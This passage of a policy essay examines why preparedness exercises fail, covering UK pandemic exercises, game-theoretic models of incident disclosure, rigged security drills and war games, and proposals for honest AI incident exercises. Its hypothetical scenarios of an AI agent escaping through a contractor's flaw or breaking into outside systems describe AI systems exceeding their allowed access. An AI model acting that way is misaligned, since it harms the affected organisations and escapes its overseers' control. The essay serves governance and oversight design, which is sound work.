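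The lack of an owner seems the most damaging of these causes, since a capable owner can ask for money, brief a successor and send the report to a care home. But an owner can't fix a narrow scenario, because even a conscientious one will work through the wrong list of lessons.

### Exercise Pegasus

The next big British exercise, Exercise Pegasus, avoided some of these faults. It took place in autumn 2025 and was the first of its kind in nearly a decade, according to NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*. The Covid-19 inquiry had recommended a UK-wide exercise at least every three years.

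The disease in Pegasus was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, so participants could not just repeat what they had done about flu or Covid-19. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), the three main days of the exercise were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, and they covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of the disease. Participants could therefore practise an early response, which Cygnus had not allowed.

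Thousands of people from all parts of the UK took part. Seventeen local resilience forums had already tried a preparatory tabletop exercise, more than twice as many as took part in Cygnus. They reported inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*, so the old problems remained.

In March 2026 the government replaced its 2011 flu strategy with one that covers all five main routes of infection. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) includes some early findings from Pegasus. It calls for access to a wider group of scientific advisers, continued contact between experts inside and outside government, and close cooperation among the four UK nations. These aims are sensible but hard to check as worded, since an official could claim to have widened the group of advisers by adding one person.

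The UK government also says that the strategy is not a pandemic response plan and does not set out operational roles. In 2025, NHS England was working on a separate response plan, starting with airborne diseases. That plan should be a better test of whether Pegasus changed planning, because readers will be able to compare the roles it assigns with those in earlier plans.

Only the early findings appear to have been available by December 2026. On its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) page, the UK government promises the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the three main exercise days. The delay is partly justified because the government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026 and wanted to report on everything together. But participants may change jobs or forget what went wrong in the meantime. A short report after each phase would have reached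 local planners sooner.

Outsiders can now track follow-up somewhat more easily. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) page, last updated on 27 November 2026, links to a public dashboard on the government's progress. The dashboard covers the inquiry's recommendations, so the lessons of Pegasus will need similar public tracking.

### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke offered a more cynical explanation of why plans fail. He argued that some plans are "fantasy documents", whose main function is to persuade the public, regulators and even the planners themselves that a danger is under control. Organisations write them for events so large or unfamiliar that nobody has the experience to know whether the plan would work, such as nuclear war, huge oil spills and an evacuation around the Shoreham nuclear plant. Planners make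 such events seem manageable by comparing them to something familiar, as when civil defence officials treated nuclear war like a very bad natural disaster. Clarke did not think planners were necessarily lying, because they may believe their own plans.

Britain's 2011 flu strategy fits this description quite well. Officials believed that a country "ready for flu" would be "ready for anything", the kind of comparison Clarke had in mind. The inquiry complained that the strategy described what to expect but not what to do or who should do it, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

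The Cygnus report stated plainly that the country was not ready, so it was not a fantasy document. The reassurance came from the response to the report. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he found the readiness board "reassuring" because it was a "resourced structure". About a year before he took office, a senior official had warned that the board lacked resources. An action plan can therefore reassure people as much as the original plan did, especially if they know that a board exists but don't know when it last met.

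Some disaster researchers reply that planning and rehearsal are valuable even when the plan fails, because people get to know one another and learn to work together. New York lost its emergency operations centre on 11 September 2001, when 7 World Trade Center collapsed. City officials had prepared a pier on the Hudson River for a biological attack exercise the next day, and within days they were running the response from there. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who studied the move, argued that the city's emergency organisation had survived the loss of its building. The exercise only partly explains this, because the pier was available by luck and many of the same officials had already worked together in real emergencies.

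Pam also gives this reply some support, but it shows how quickly the benefit can fade. Only 13 months after the first workshops, the federal coordinator brought in IEM's planners to remind people what they had agreed to. Good relationships also have limits. A FEMA official who knew the right person in New Orleans could have got an honest answer about the buses within minutes, but the city would still have been short of drivers.

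## When do competing interests make a joint exercise fail?

The New Orleans official who admitted that the city lacked bus drivers had little to lose by saying so. A developer that admits its agent broke into someone else's system may lose customers, face a lawsuit and help a competitor. An exercise can make a developer more open only if the developer doesn't have too much to lose. A small game with invented numbers shows where that limit lies.

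### A disclosure game

Suppose two developers, A and B, use the same testing contractor, and each discovers that one of its agents has escaped through a flaw in the contractor's system. Each must decide whether to tell the government at once or stay silent, without knowing what the other will do. If both disclose, the contractor repairs the flaw and neither company looks worse than the other, so each gets 4 points. If both stay silent, they avoid embarrassment for now but the flaw remains, so each gets 2. If only one discloses, it takes all the blame and gets 0, while its silent rival benefits from the repair and gets 3. In the table, A's points come first.

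| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will disclose. A can then expect the following points on average:

- Disclosure: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- Silence: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

A does better by disclosing if it thinks the probability that B will disclose, p, is above 2/3 (the point at which 4p exceeds p + 2). The game is therefore an assurance problem. If A thinks B is as likely to disclose as not, disclosure is worth an expected 2 points and silence 2.5, so A stays silent. If an exercise raises A's estimate to 80 per cent, disclosure is worth 3.2 points and silence 2.8, so A discloses without any new law.

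However, a promise from B's executives shouldn't raise p by much. Even if B plans to stay silent, it gets 3 points when A discloses and only 2 when A doesn't, so B has a reason to promise disclosure whatever it intends to do. A would learn more from seeing that B's lawyers had approved a notice and that B had someone on duty to send it.

Now suppose that customers leave a company that admits an escape and sign up with its silent rival, which therefore gets 5 points instead of 3. Staying silent then gives A an expected 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2 points. Disclosure is better only if 4p > 3p + 2, which is impossible because the probability p would have to exceed 2. More trust doesn't help, because even if A is certain that B will disclose, A gets 5 points by staying silent and 4 by disclosing. Both companies therefore stay silent and get 2 points each, although each would get 4 if both disclosed.

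A penalty for silence can make disclosure the better choice. Suppose a silent company loses c points on average, and p is the probability A assigns to B disclosing. A then does better by disclosing when 4p > 3p + 2 − c, or c > 2 − p. A penalty above 2 works whatever the companies expect of each other, while a penalty between 1 and 2 works only if they trust each other enough to disclose. At 1.5, for example, A discloses if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, so an exercise becomes useful again. The average penalty depends on the chance of getting caught. If the authorities find out about only one silent company in four, they have to take more than 8 points from each company they catch to bring the average above 2.

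*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) uses a similar model of regulators and AI companies, in which one side moves first, knowing that the other will then choose its best response. A regulator that moved first in the disclosure game would set the average penalty just above 2. But the paper's basic model has only one company, so it leaves out the competitor whose gain makes the penalty necessary. The paper also has no data on how real companies respond.

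### What costless statements can convey

Most of what people say in a tabletop exercise carries no direct penalty and is hard to check, which economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a well-informed person can convey through cheap talk to someone who then has to make a decision. In the model, the informed person reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into, and can convey more when the two people's preferences are closer.

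Suppose a model must go offline for repairs, and only the developer knows how many hours the work needs. Any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The agency wants to order a shutdown of exactly that length, while the developer always wants one ten hours shorter. If the agency believed whatever it was told, a developer that needed 80 hours would say 70. The agency would learn to add ten, the developer would subtract more, and soon the agency could not work out the repair time from the exact figures.

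The developer can still be honest if its message is cruder. If each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the outcome it wants, the developer can truthfully say "short" for anything under 70 hours and "long" for anything over. The agency then orders 35 hours for "short" and 85 for "long", the middle of each range. A developer that needs exactly 70 hours would like 60, which is halfway between the two orders, so it gains nothing by saying one rather than the other. If the two sides differed by only two hours, the developer could honestly use five ranges instead of two. If they differed by 25 hours or more, the agency would ignore the developer and order 50 hours every time.

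MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that people can reveal everything to each other when their interests are identical, but can tell each other nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found broadly the same pattern in the laboratory. Messages became less informative as the players' preferences moved apart, although the players did not behave exactly as the theory predicts.

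Exercise organisers have reason to worry about vague words. If a developer says that it would report a "serious" incident "promptly", it may not have made a plan yet, or it may have a plan that the agency would dislike. Asking for a number of hours helps if there is no plan yet, but a developer with an unwelcome plan may just give a more precise answer that is no more reliable.

The effect of competing interests depends partly on whether participants' claims can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it, and treats these as two ends of a range. An exercise can include both kinds of communication. A developer's claim that it would call within two hours is cheap talk. A timed test call provides evidence, although the developer could still put its best employee on duty that day.

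### Fear of the enforcer

The presence of a regulator or prosecutor can discourage honesty. Suppose the authorities in the original disclosure game, where the silent rival gets 3, fine a company f points for an incident it has admitted. Disclosure is then worth 4p − f, and is the better choice only when p exceeds (2 + f)/3. If the fine is 1 point or more, disclosure is never the better choice, however much the companies trust each other. Punishment therefore encourages disclosure only if the penalty for silence is larger than the penalty for admission.

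The same applies to weaknesses that come up in an exercise. An engineer who says that a shutdown tool often fails may be giving a prosecutor evidence that the company knew about the problem. When participants are worried about this, lawyers will probably answer for engineers, and every answer will match a legal deadline. If a developer says it would notify New York at hour 72 in every scenario, the organiser has probably learned nothing about the company beyond what the law requires of it.

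The idea that a regulator makes participants less candid is an inference, because no published AI exercise has shown it happening. It is more plausible now that California has sued OpenAI, which says it had shared information with the attorney general's office. But the Bank of England got detailed answers from firms that it and other regulators supervise. Those regulators already had data on the firms' holdings, so a false answer would have been fairly easy to detect. AI regulators have much less information to check a developer's answers against.

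People may also cheat if a poor result would cost them money. The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE), makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards defended it against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, and the site's manager became suspicious when they won all four. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two of the defenders had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. The inspectors concluded that the results were unreliable.

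The guards worked for Wackenhut Services, whose employees also helped to plan the tests. The company's fee depended partly on its performance. The two defenders denied that the simulations had influenced what they did, and The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* quotes a Wackenhut executive as saying that "there was nothing wrong with what occurred". He added that nobody would have objected if the guards had lost, because everyone had expected them to. He was probably right, but then cheating might have gone unnoticed if the guards had won only the attacks they were supposed to win. The manager could recognise a suspicious result only because somebody had predicted the outcome beforehand.

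Current and former guards told the inspectors that such cheating went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which wall the attackers would approach, and some guards had covered the sensors on their equipment with tape or mud so that simulated shots would not register. The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it, and the two employees accused of involvement denied passing on secret details of the tests. The evidence for the 2003 incident is therefore much stronger than that for a pattern over two decades.

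A further problem arose at Y-12 in 2012, when the department inspected the guards after a security breach. The DOE Office of Inspector General confirmed that many guards and their supervisors had received a written test and its answers in advance. According to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012), the company said its employees had not meant to do anything wrong, and it later lost the contract. The Center for Public Integrity's *More fudging on Energy Department guard force tests* describes similar findings about the unit that protected the energy secretary. The unit's examiners had given guards advance notice of tests in 2011 and 2012 and drilled them on the answers.

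AI exercises don't yet have scores that affect a company's income. If a government began to award contracts or lighter regulation based on such scores, developers would have a similar motive to find out the injects in advance.

### A convenient scenario

The sponsor of an exercise chooses the events and the rules, so it can get a reassuring result without anyone cheating during the exercise. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game that cost $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* records that more than 13,500 military personnel took part at 25 locations. The command had a stake in the result because it was assessing its own ideas about fast, decisive warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy side, Red, against the American side, Blue.

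Red attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated Blue's naval battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). The controllers then restored most of the ships. Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), states that they counted only four as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because Blue needed the others to continue. A fault in the simulation had favoured Red, but when a retired naval officer corrected for it, his count of Blue's losses fell by only one ship.

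Restoring the ships was reasonable in itself, because thousands of people were waiting to practise and would have learned little if the exercise had ended in its first week. The later interventions are harder to defend. From 29 July the exercise director and Blue's senior adviser largely controlled what Red's forces did. The controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and attack them, and planned to turn off any that survived. For a time, only Blue could start a fight at night. When Blue lacked the strength to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them.

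Van Riper was defending his own performance, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) left open whether the organisers had made Blue's victory inevitable. But the controllers' messages he reproduces support his account of the later stages. The sponsor nevertheless called the exercise its "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its ideas to date. It could fairly have claimed that the troops got useful practice, but not that its ideas had worked against an enemy free to resist them. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) think that the command's credibility never recovered, though Anderson had been on the Red team.

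Umpires can distort an exercise in the same way without instructions from the sponsor. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, when Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway, several of their aircraft carriers sank in the game. The umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending their superiors, and Japan then lost the real battle.

For AI, a convenient scenario might be one in which the sponsor is the victim. A developer that paid for an exercise could choose a scenario in which foreign spies steal its model over one in which its own AI agent escapes. A security agency might avoid a scenario in which it had known about a software flaw and kept it secret. This is also an inference, and CISA's focus on attacks against AI in 2024 was probably just a failure of foresight. A 2006 study of local government recommended examining the sponsor's influence early. An organiser can do this by asking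 which plausible event would embarrass the sponsor most, then checking whether the scenario includes it.

### Friendly opponents

The choice of opponent can weaken a test as much as the choice of events. In mock attacks on American nuclear power plants, the industry used to supply the attackers, sometimes using guards from the plant being tested. After September 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted a better-trained attack force. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) reports that industry representatives preferred to keep the old arrangement. They feared that a permanent team would become more skilled than the attackers NRC rules required plants to be able to stop. The objection was fair, because a plant should not fail for losing to a stronger enemy than the rules describe. But the objection also suited companies that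 might otherwise have had to pay for better defences.

In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, hired the Wackenhut Corporation to run a new mock attack force. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the country's nuclear power plants, so it would often be testing its own employees. A manager at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wondered whether it might attack plants guarded by its competitors harder than those it guarded itself. The Project On Government Oversight, which campaigns against misconduct in government, called the arrangement "a blatant conflict of interest".

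The NRC answered that Wackenhut's knowledge of nuclear plants should make its people better attackers. NRC inspectors also chose the targets, approved the attack plans and watched the exercises. One commissioner thought the old system had a worse conflict of interest because it let plants use their own guards as attackers.

The industry promised the NRC that the manager of the attack force would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that guards from other companies could join, and that nobody would take part in an attack on their own plant. The inspector general considered these steps reasonable. But they were voluntary, the NRC could not enforce them, and nobody could guarantee that the two parts of the company would keep secrets from each other. In March 2006 the manager who was supposed to keep them apart moved to another operations job at Wackenhut. The inspector general also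 learned that an employee on loan to the Nuclear Energy Institute may have leaked the date of an exercise at a plant run by their own company.

The inspector general's staff saw no sign of cheating when they observed exercises at three plants, and they thought NRC inspectors had adequate means of detecting it. So the case doesn't show that Wackenhut rigged a test. But the arrangement gave critics good reason to doubt a plant's success even when the guards had earned it.

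The same problem could arise in AI exercises, because few people outside the developers and their contractors know how an advanced agent might escape. A contractor that earns most of its income from one developer might hesitate to design a scenario that humiliates its client. If the developer then did well, outsiders would have difficulty telling whether it was well prepared or the scenario was easy.

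### Classified information

Secrecy can harm an exercise even when everyone wants it to succeed. Officials may know why a plan would fail but be unable to tell the people who made it. For example, a developer's plan for responding to a theft might rely on a security product that an intelligence agency knows a foreign service has broken. If the agency's representative can't mention this, the participants will approve a bad plan.

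Secrecy can also limit what can happen in an exercise. On 1 August 2002, the Red side in Millennium Challenge asked to use chemical weapons. The controllers refused on the grounds that Blue's response would have involved information classified above the exercise's level. They had refused the same request three days earlier on the grounds that it did not fit the character Van Riper was playing. Both reasons may have been genuine, but an organiser should be suspicious when controllers give a new reason for the same refusal.

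After an exercise ends, secrecy delays the lessons from it. The Pentagon released part of Van Riper's report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it and after five agencies had reviewed it. The public had known about the dispute since *Army Times* quoted Van Riper in 2002, but could not check the details.

The NSA's tests for covered frontier models are classified, so a developer could take part in an exercise without learning which capability the agency worries about most. Giving security clearances to a few of the developer's employees would help, but they would then have to persuade colleagues to change a plan without being allowed to explain why.

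### Rival agencies

Agencies compete for money, staff and authority. In an exercise, each may want to show that it should be in charge, and may be reluctant to admit that another could do the job better. One sign of this rivalry is that two agencies claim the same task and neither will accept a decision about who should do it. Another is that an agency sends someone too junior to make concessions.

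The mock attacks on nuclear plants may be an example. In June 2003 the Department of Energy offered in writing to supply the NRC with an attack force, but NRC staff did not mention the offer when they presented five options to the commissioners that year. The inspector general thought the offer was viable and should have been on the list. The director of the NRC's security office recalled that the staff had doubted whether the department had enough people. A manager thought the commissioners could have inferred the department's involvement from the more general option of using another government body.

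A wish to avoid depending on another agency might also explain the omission, but the inspector general reported no evidence of this. The offer might not have removed the problem either, because the department would probably have hired the attackers from Wackenhut Services, the subsidiary that was guarding Y-12 when its guards saw the test scenarios in advance.

Rivalry could cause more trouble in American AI oversight, because several offices have overlapping roles and the White House's task force has not finished deciding between them. If a developer calls the FBI first, the FBI may get the best evidence and much of the credit. An exercise could expose this competition, but the agencies' participants could not settle it unless someone above them agreed to accept the result.

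### Trade secrets and competition law

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep secrets from one another. A detailed account of an escape may reveal how a company trains its agents or how much computing power it has. Competition law is another difficulty, because rivals generally may not agree to limit what they sell. If two developers in an exercise discuss delaying their next models by two months, a lawyer may worry that they are making an illegal agreement, even if the delay is meant to give hospitals time to repair a flaw.

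In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Their statement covers much of what developers would need to tell one another after a break-in, such as which internet addresses an attacker used. It less clearly covers a joint decision about release dates or a discussion of each company's spare capacity.

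A company can also use commercial secrecy as an excuse. A developer that calls its incident procedure a trade secret may be protecting a valuable procedure or hiding the lack of one. An organiser can test the claim by asking what a competitor would gain from the information. A competitor could profit from knowing how an agent was trained, but would gain little from knowing who takes emergency calls on Sundays. If a company refuses to share even that contact, commercial secrecy is unlikely to be the real reason.

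### Rival states

Countries can learn about each other's weaknesses from an exercise. If an American team shows how quickly it can trace an attack, a Chinese team learns how long China's hackers have before someone identifies them, and vice versa. Each side therefore has a reason to hide its best methods or to exaggerate them. The usual signs of this would be prepared statements, players who won't discuss their own country's systems, and scenarios in which the culprit is always a terrorist group.

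An exercise can also alarm a state that doesn't take part. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack. A large American exercise on disabling foreign data centres might similarly worry China.

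Rival states do share some interests, though. Neither the United States nor China would benefit from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other. They could probably practise sending a warning and confirming its receipt, since this reveals little about how either country detects attacks. An exercise on working out who was responsible would reveal much more. This is again an inference, because no AI exercise with official teams from both countries is publicly known.

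### Exercises in place of rules

A participant may gain more from attending an exercise than from fixing anything afterwards. A company can tell legislators that it already works closely with the government and doesn't need a new law. A regulator can point to the same exercise when asked why it has not written one. Neither has to lie, and both may prefer an exercise that goes smoothly.

Unified Vision 2001, an earlier exercise by Millennium Challenge's sponsor, Joint Forces Command, illustrates the danger. According to War on the Rocks, the controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. Blue's commander had never known where the missiles were, but the controllers assumed that future American sensors would find them. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas, and members who read only that report would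 have had no reason to doubt it. When Van Riper complained, he was promised that the next year's exercise would be honest.

There is no comparable evidence about AI exercises. The developers' private planning for a disaster seems to include ways to influence Congress, but companies have a right to tell legislators what they think, and their advice may be good. An exercise would be suspicious if it was well publicised, no corrections were published, and its sponsor cited it as a reason to delay a binding rule. But exercises can equally strengthen the case for rules. An exercise on the theft of model weights, for instance, might lead legislators to ask why California and New York do not require a report of the theft itself.

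### Duties first or dialogue first?

Critics of voluntary arrangements want enforceable duties before, or at least alongside, joint exercises. Some Democrats in Congress took this view of the White House's AI task force. The Wackenhut case supports them, because the NRC had to rely on promises it could not enforce. The Nuclear Energy Institute's security director also acknowledged that only two of the three promises could be checked, and that the third, about who really supervised the attack force, rested on the chief executive's word. Critics can also cite OpenAI, which took weeks to report the Medicare break-in when it had no legal duty to do so.

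CISA took the opposite approach in 2024, when it invited companies to exercises and asked them to report incidents voluntarily. The case for a voluntary approach is that officials need to hear about problems no law yet describes, and people are more likely to mention these in a conversation than in a legal filing. A legal duty to report also covers only what legislators anticipated, and California's legislators did not anticipate an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

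Much of this dispute depends on how much a silent company gains when its rival discloses. If it gets 3 points, as in the original disclosure game, dialogue can build enough trust to change conduct, and heavy penalties may be unnecessary. If it gets 5, dialogue will fail without a penalty, as the critics argue.

The events of 2026 don't show clearly which game the developers are playing. OpenAI did eventually tell Australia about the break-in, which suggests that silence was not always the better choice, but OpenAI may have expected the Australians to find out anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic both support a reporting duty in Australia. Their support would make sense if silence earns 5 points, because a large enough penalty on both companies would give each of them 4 points instead of 2. It would also make sense if they think a law is coming and want to influence it.

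The critics have the better argument about the initial notice, because giving notice is simple, a regulator can check the date, and a company that delays may gain at the expense of one that doesn't. Dialogue is more useful for what the law can't easily specify, such as which engineer should join the call and what the agency should do before the facts are clear.

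## How should an exercise be built so that rivals and their overseers take part honestly?

A law requiring developers to report a break-in within 72 hours can't make their engineers admit in a rehearsal that they would miss the deadline. Whether they do depends largely on choices the organiser makes months earlier, starting with who runs the exercise.

### The convener and the money

The best convener is probably a body that neither sells models nor punishes the companies that do. Any participant that ran the exercise could bias it in its own favour or make the others less candid, even though a developer knows most about how its own agents fail and a regulator could insist on repairs afterwards. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre comes closest to this description, because developers already give it their models, though it has no permanent legal standing. A university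 would be more independent of the government but would have less access to secrets.

An organiser could also ask to join the National Level Exercise, which FEMA runs every two years. The current one concerns cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, and runs from April 2026 into 2027. Legis1, a political news service, names an association of electricity companies among the participants but no AI developer. Joining would save a lot of work, but the government doesn't publish the results, and other departments run large exercises that they don't have to coordinate with FEMA's.

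Suppose a yearly exercise costs $600,000. If three developers each paid a third, any of them could threaten to end it by leaving. It would be safer for a public grant to cover half and for each developer to pay $100,000 a year. The developers would pay three years' fees in advance and have no right to approve the scenario or the report. A developer that left would then lose its seat, but the exercise would still have its funding.

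### Who attends

Each organisation should send someone with the authority to make commitments on its behalf. A developer should send the executive who can stop a training run, an engineer who knows how to stop one, a lawyer and whoever is on call at night. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) provides for an extent-of-play agreement, a formal document setting out how far each organisation will take part. For an AI exercise, the agreement could name these four people, state what they may agree to on the spot and list the records they will bring. If an agency planned to send only a junior official, the organiser would find out in time to object.

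Senior people can also make an exercise less honest, since an engineer may not want to tell the chief executive that a shutdown tool fails. Engineers should therefore answer first, and executives should join when there is something to decide. It can also help to remove a leader from the exercise, because the other participants need to know if a developer's plan depends on one person. Hurley, writing for IT Brew, quotes a consultant to electricity companies who adds events such as a chief information officer getting stuck in an elevator.

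### Objectives and the scenario

The organiser should decide what to measure before inventing events. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley that many companies hold tabletop exercises without a clear aim and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". FEMA wants objectives to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, a city's staff must send a public alert within 15 minutes of first hearing of a chemical spill.

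HSEEP's performance targets combine a task, its size and a time limit. A target for an AI exercise might read: "Within four hours of confirming that an agent has entered outside systems, the developer speaks to a duty officer at each of up to three affected organisations." An email to an unwatched mailbox would not meet this target because the developer must speak to a duty officer.

Players shouldn't write the scenario, but outsiders may not know the companies' systems well enough to write a realistic one. FEMA solves this by using planners from the participating organisations as "trusted agents", who know the events in advance and normally don't play. Rivals need more protection than trust, because scenarios can leak, as they did when guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant saw test scenarios in advance. The organiser could write two versions of each inject (an event introduced during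 the exercise), show each planner only the parts that need a technical check, and toss a coin on the morning of the exercise to choose which version of each to use. With six injects, a team coached on one version of each would have a 1 in 64 chance of facing exactly the versions it had prepared for.

The organiser could avoid a convenient scenario by asking each participant to propose events that would be awkward for the others. Developers would probably suggest a regulator's unread mailbox, and regulators a company lawyer who is slow to respond. A company might use its proposals to attack a competitor, so an independent writer should choose among them and remove anything that points to one firm. Participants could correct technical errors but not veto an event. Adopting FEMA's rule against major changes after the final planning meeting would make it harder for a sponsor to soften the scenario.

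The facilitator's notes need similar care. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), the scenario document that CISA published after its first AI exercise includes "desired discussion outcomes" as well as the injects and questions. Players who read it beforehand would know which answers the organiser wanted.

HSEEP also allows a contingency inject, which gives players another chance when they haven't taken an expected action. If a developer forgets to call an agency, for example, the facilitator might have the agency call first. This keeps the exercise moving but can hide the failure, so evaluators should record the missed call before anyone prompts the developer.

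### Private answers

Teams should send their first answers privately to the organiser, who can combine them as the Bank of England did in its market exercise. But totals hide very little when there are only three developers. If the organiser announces that the developers together want seven outside investigators, a developer that asked for two knows that the other two asked for five in total. If two developers share their requests with each other, they can work out the third's exactly.

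The organiser could announce only that the developers together want more investigators than exist, and tell each company privately which of its assumptions have failed. Participants would learn less about one another, so they might have to accept some corrections on trust. An independent evaluator should therefore check the organiser's calculations.

The form should also ask for evidence where it exists, such as the date of the last test call or the record of the last shutdown, because answers given in private can still be false. A developer could still leave out an embarrassing record, but it would find it harder to pass off an untested plan as tested.

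### From findings to repairs

FEMA tells evaluators to observe without attributing remarks to individuals, and to compare what happened with what should have happened under existing plans. Secure Community Network's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2024), a template for such exercises, likewise states that evaluators don't assess individual players. Evaluators then look for the root cause of any difference. For example, a notice may be late because it needed a lawyer's approval and the weekend rota covers only engineers. Changing the rota or letting an engineer send the first notice would fix this, but a reminder to "communicate promptly" would not.

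Participants then hold an after-action meeting. FEMA wants them to reach consensus there on strengths, weaknesses, corrective actions, owners and deadlines. If rivals had to reach consensus, any of them could block an embarrassing finding. The evaluators should therefore decide the findings and print any objections, while each organisation agrees only to the actions it will take.

A list of corrective actions can easily look better than it is. In FEMA's example, a city whose emergency services are confused about their roles will hold a seminar, with the planning finished in 90 days and the invitations sent in 105. Officials could meet both deadlines without clearing up the confusion. A better action would be to agree on the roles by a certain date and have the evaluators test them a month later. HSEEP does call for a system to check that corrective actions have worked.

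Someone outside the participating organisations should keep the list of corrective actions. HSEEP makes each organisation responsible for carrying out its own. Legis1 reports that Congress's auditors found in 2020 that FEMA had no formal mechanism for tracking lessons and corrective actions from its national exercises, and that the government has since set up a programme and a tracking system. For AI exercises, the convener could keep the list and report overdue items to the company's board committee or the agency's head. A regulator would have more power to insist on repairs, but developers might then agree only to easy ones.

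The organiser should publish a short report within about two months, listing the participants, the objectives, the number of each type of mismatch and the number of corrective actions. The details can go into a restricted version. It is harder to decide whether the public report should link weaknesses to named organisations. If it names a company that admitted a weakness, others will admit less next time, but if it never names anyone, a company can easily ignore the repairs it needs to make. I would name an organisation only when it misses an agreed deadline without a good reason, because by then it has had the chance to be honest with little harm to itself.

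### Legal protections and their limits

The simplest protection is to label information to show how far recipients may share it. The *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, has four such labels. Information marked red in a meeting stays with the people present. Amber allows limited distribution, green allows sharing within a community, and clear sets no limit. Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* explains that a stricter form of amber keeps information inside the recipient's own organisation.

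If everything in an exercise is marked red under the Traffic Light Protocol, an engineer who learns that two plans conflict can't tell the colleague who has to fix them. Who said what could therefore be marked red, and the corrective action amber+strict. The labels are a convention that people follow to keep each other's trust. They are meant for unclassified information and don't override a court order.

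The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, distinct from the agency CISA) gives legal protection for sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address or malicious code used in an attack, and defensive measures against them. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) includes among these protections an exemption from competition law, preservation of lawyer-client privilege and confidential treatment of business information. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* also lists limits on how regulators can use shared information, but only for information that qualifies.

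Most of what people say in an exercise probably doesn't qualify, because the attack is imaginary and has no real indicators. A developer may be covered if it mentions a real flaw in widely used software, but almost certainly isn't if it admits that its lawyers need two days to approve a notice.

The act may also expire before the exercise takes place. Congress has let it lapse twice, first in September 2025, and has revived it for short periods. In early December 2026 it was in force, but only until 11 December. MeriTalk reports that the House's defence bill would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill by November. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who wants any renewal to address free speech, as a roadblock to a longer extension. It also quotes industry groups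 saying that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, depends on the act.

According to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, companies can still share information during a lapse, but the act doesn't protect what they share then. During an earlier two-month extension, Cybersecurity Dive noted that businesses that had stopped sharing might not resume because the act would soon expire again. An exercise planned for April 2027 therefore needs rules that work without the act.

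The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security and mark correctly. The government can't release it under freedom-of-information laws, and nobody may directly use a good-faith submission in a civil case without the company's consent. This protection would suit a water company that explains what would happen if its AI system stopped, but it is less clear that it would cover information about a developer's training systems. The law allows disclosure for criminal investigations, and a voluntary submission doesn't replace a report that another law requires.

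To reduce the risk of breaking competition law, the organiser can start from the government's 2014 statement on sharing cyber threat information and keep prices and release dates off the agenda. If the exercise has to cover a topic where the law is less certain, such as which developer switches off its model first, the organiser can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. In the letter, the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement. Getting a letter takes time, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

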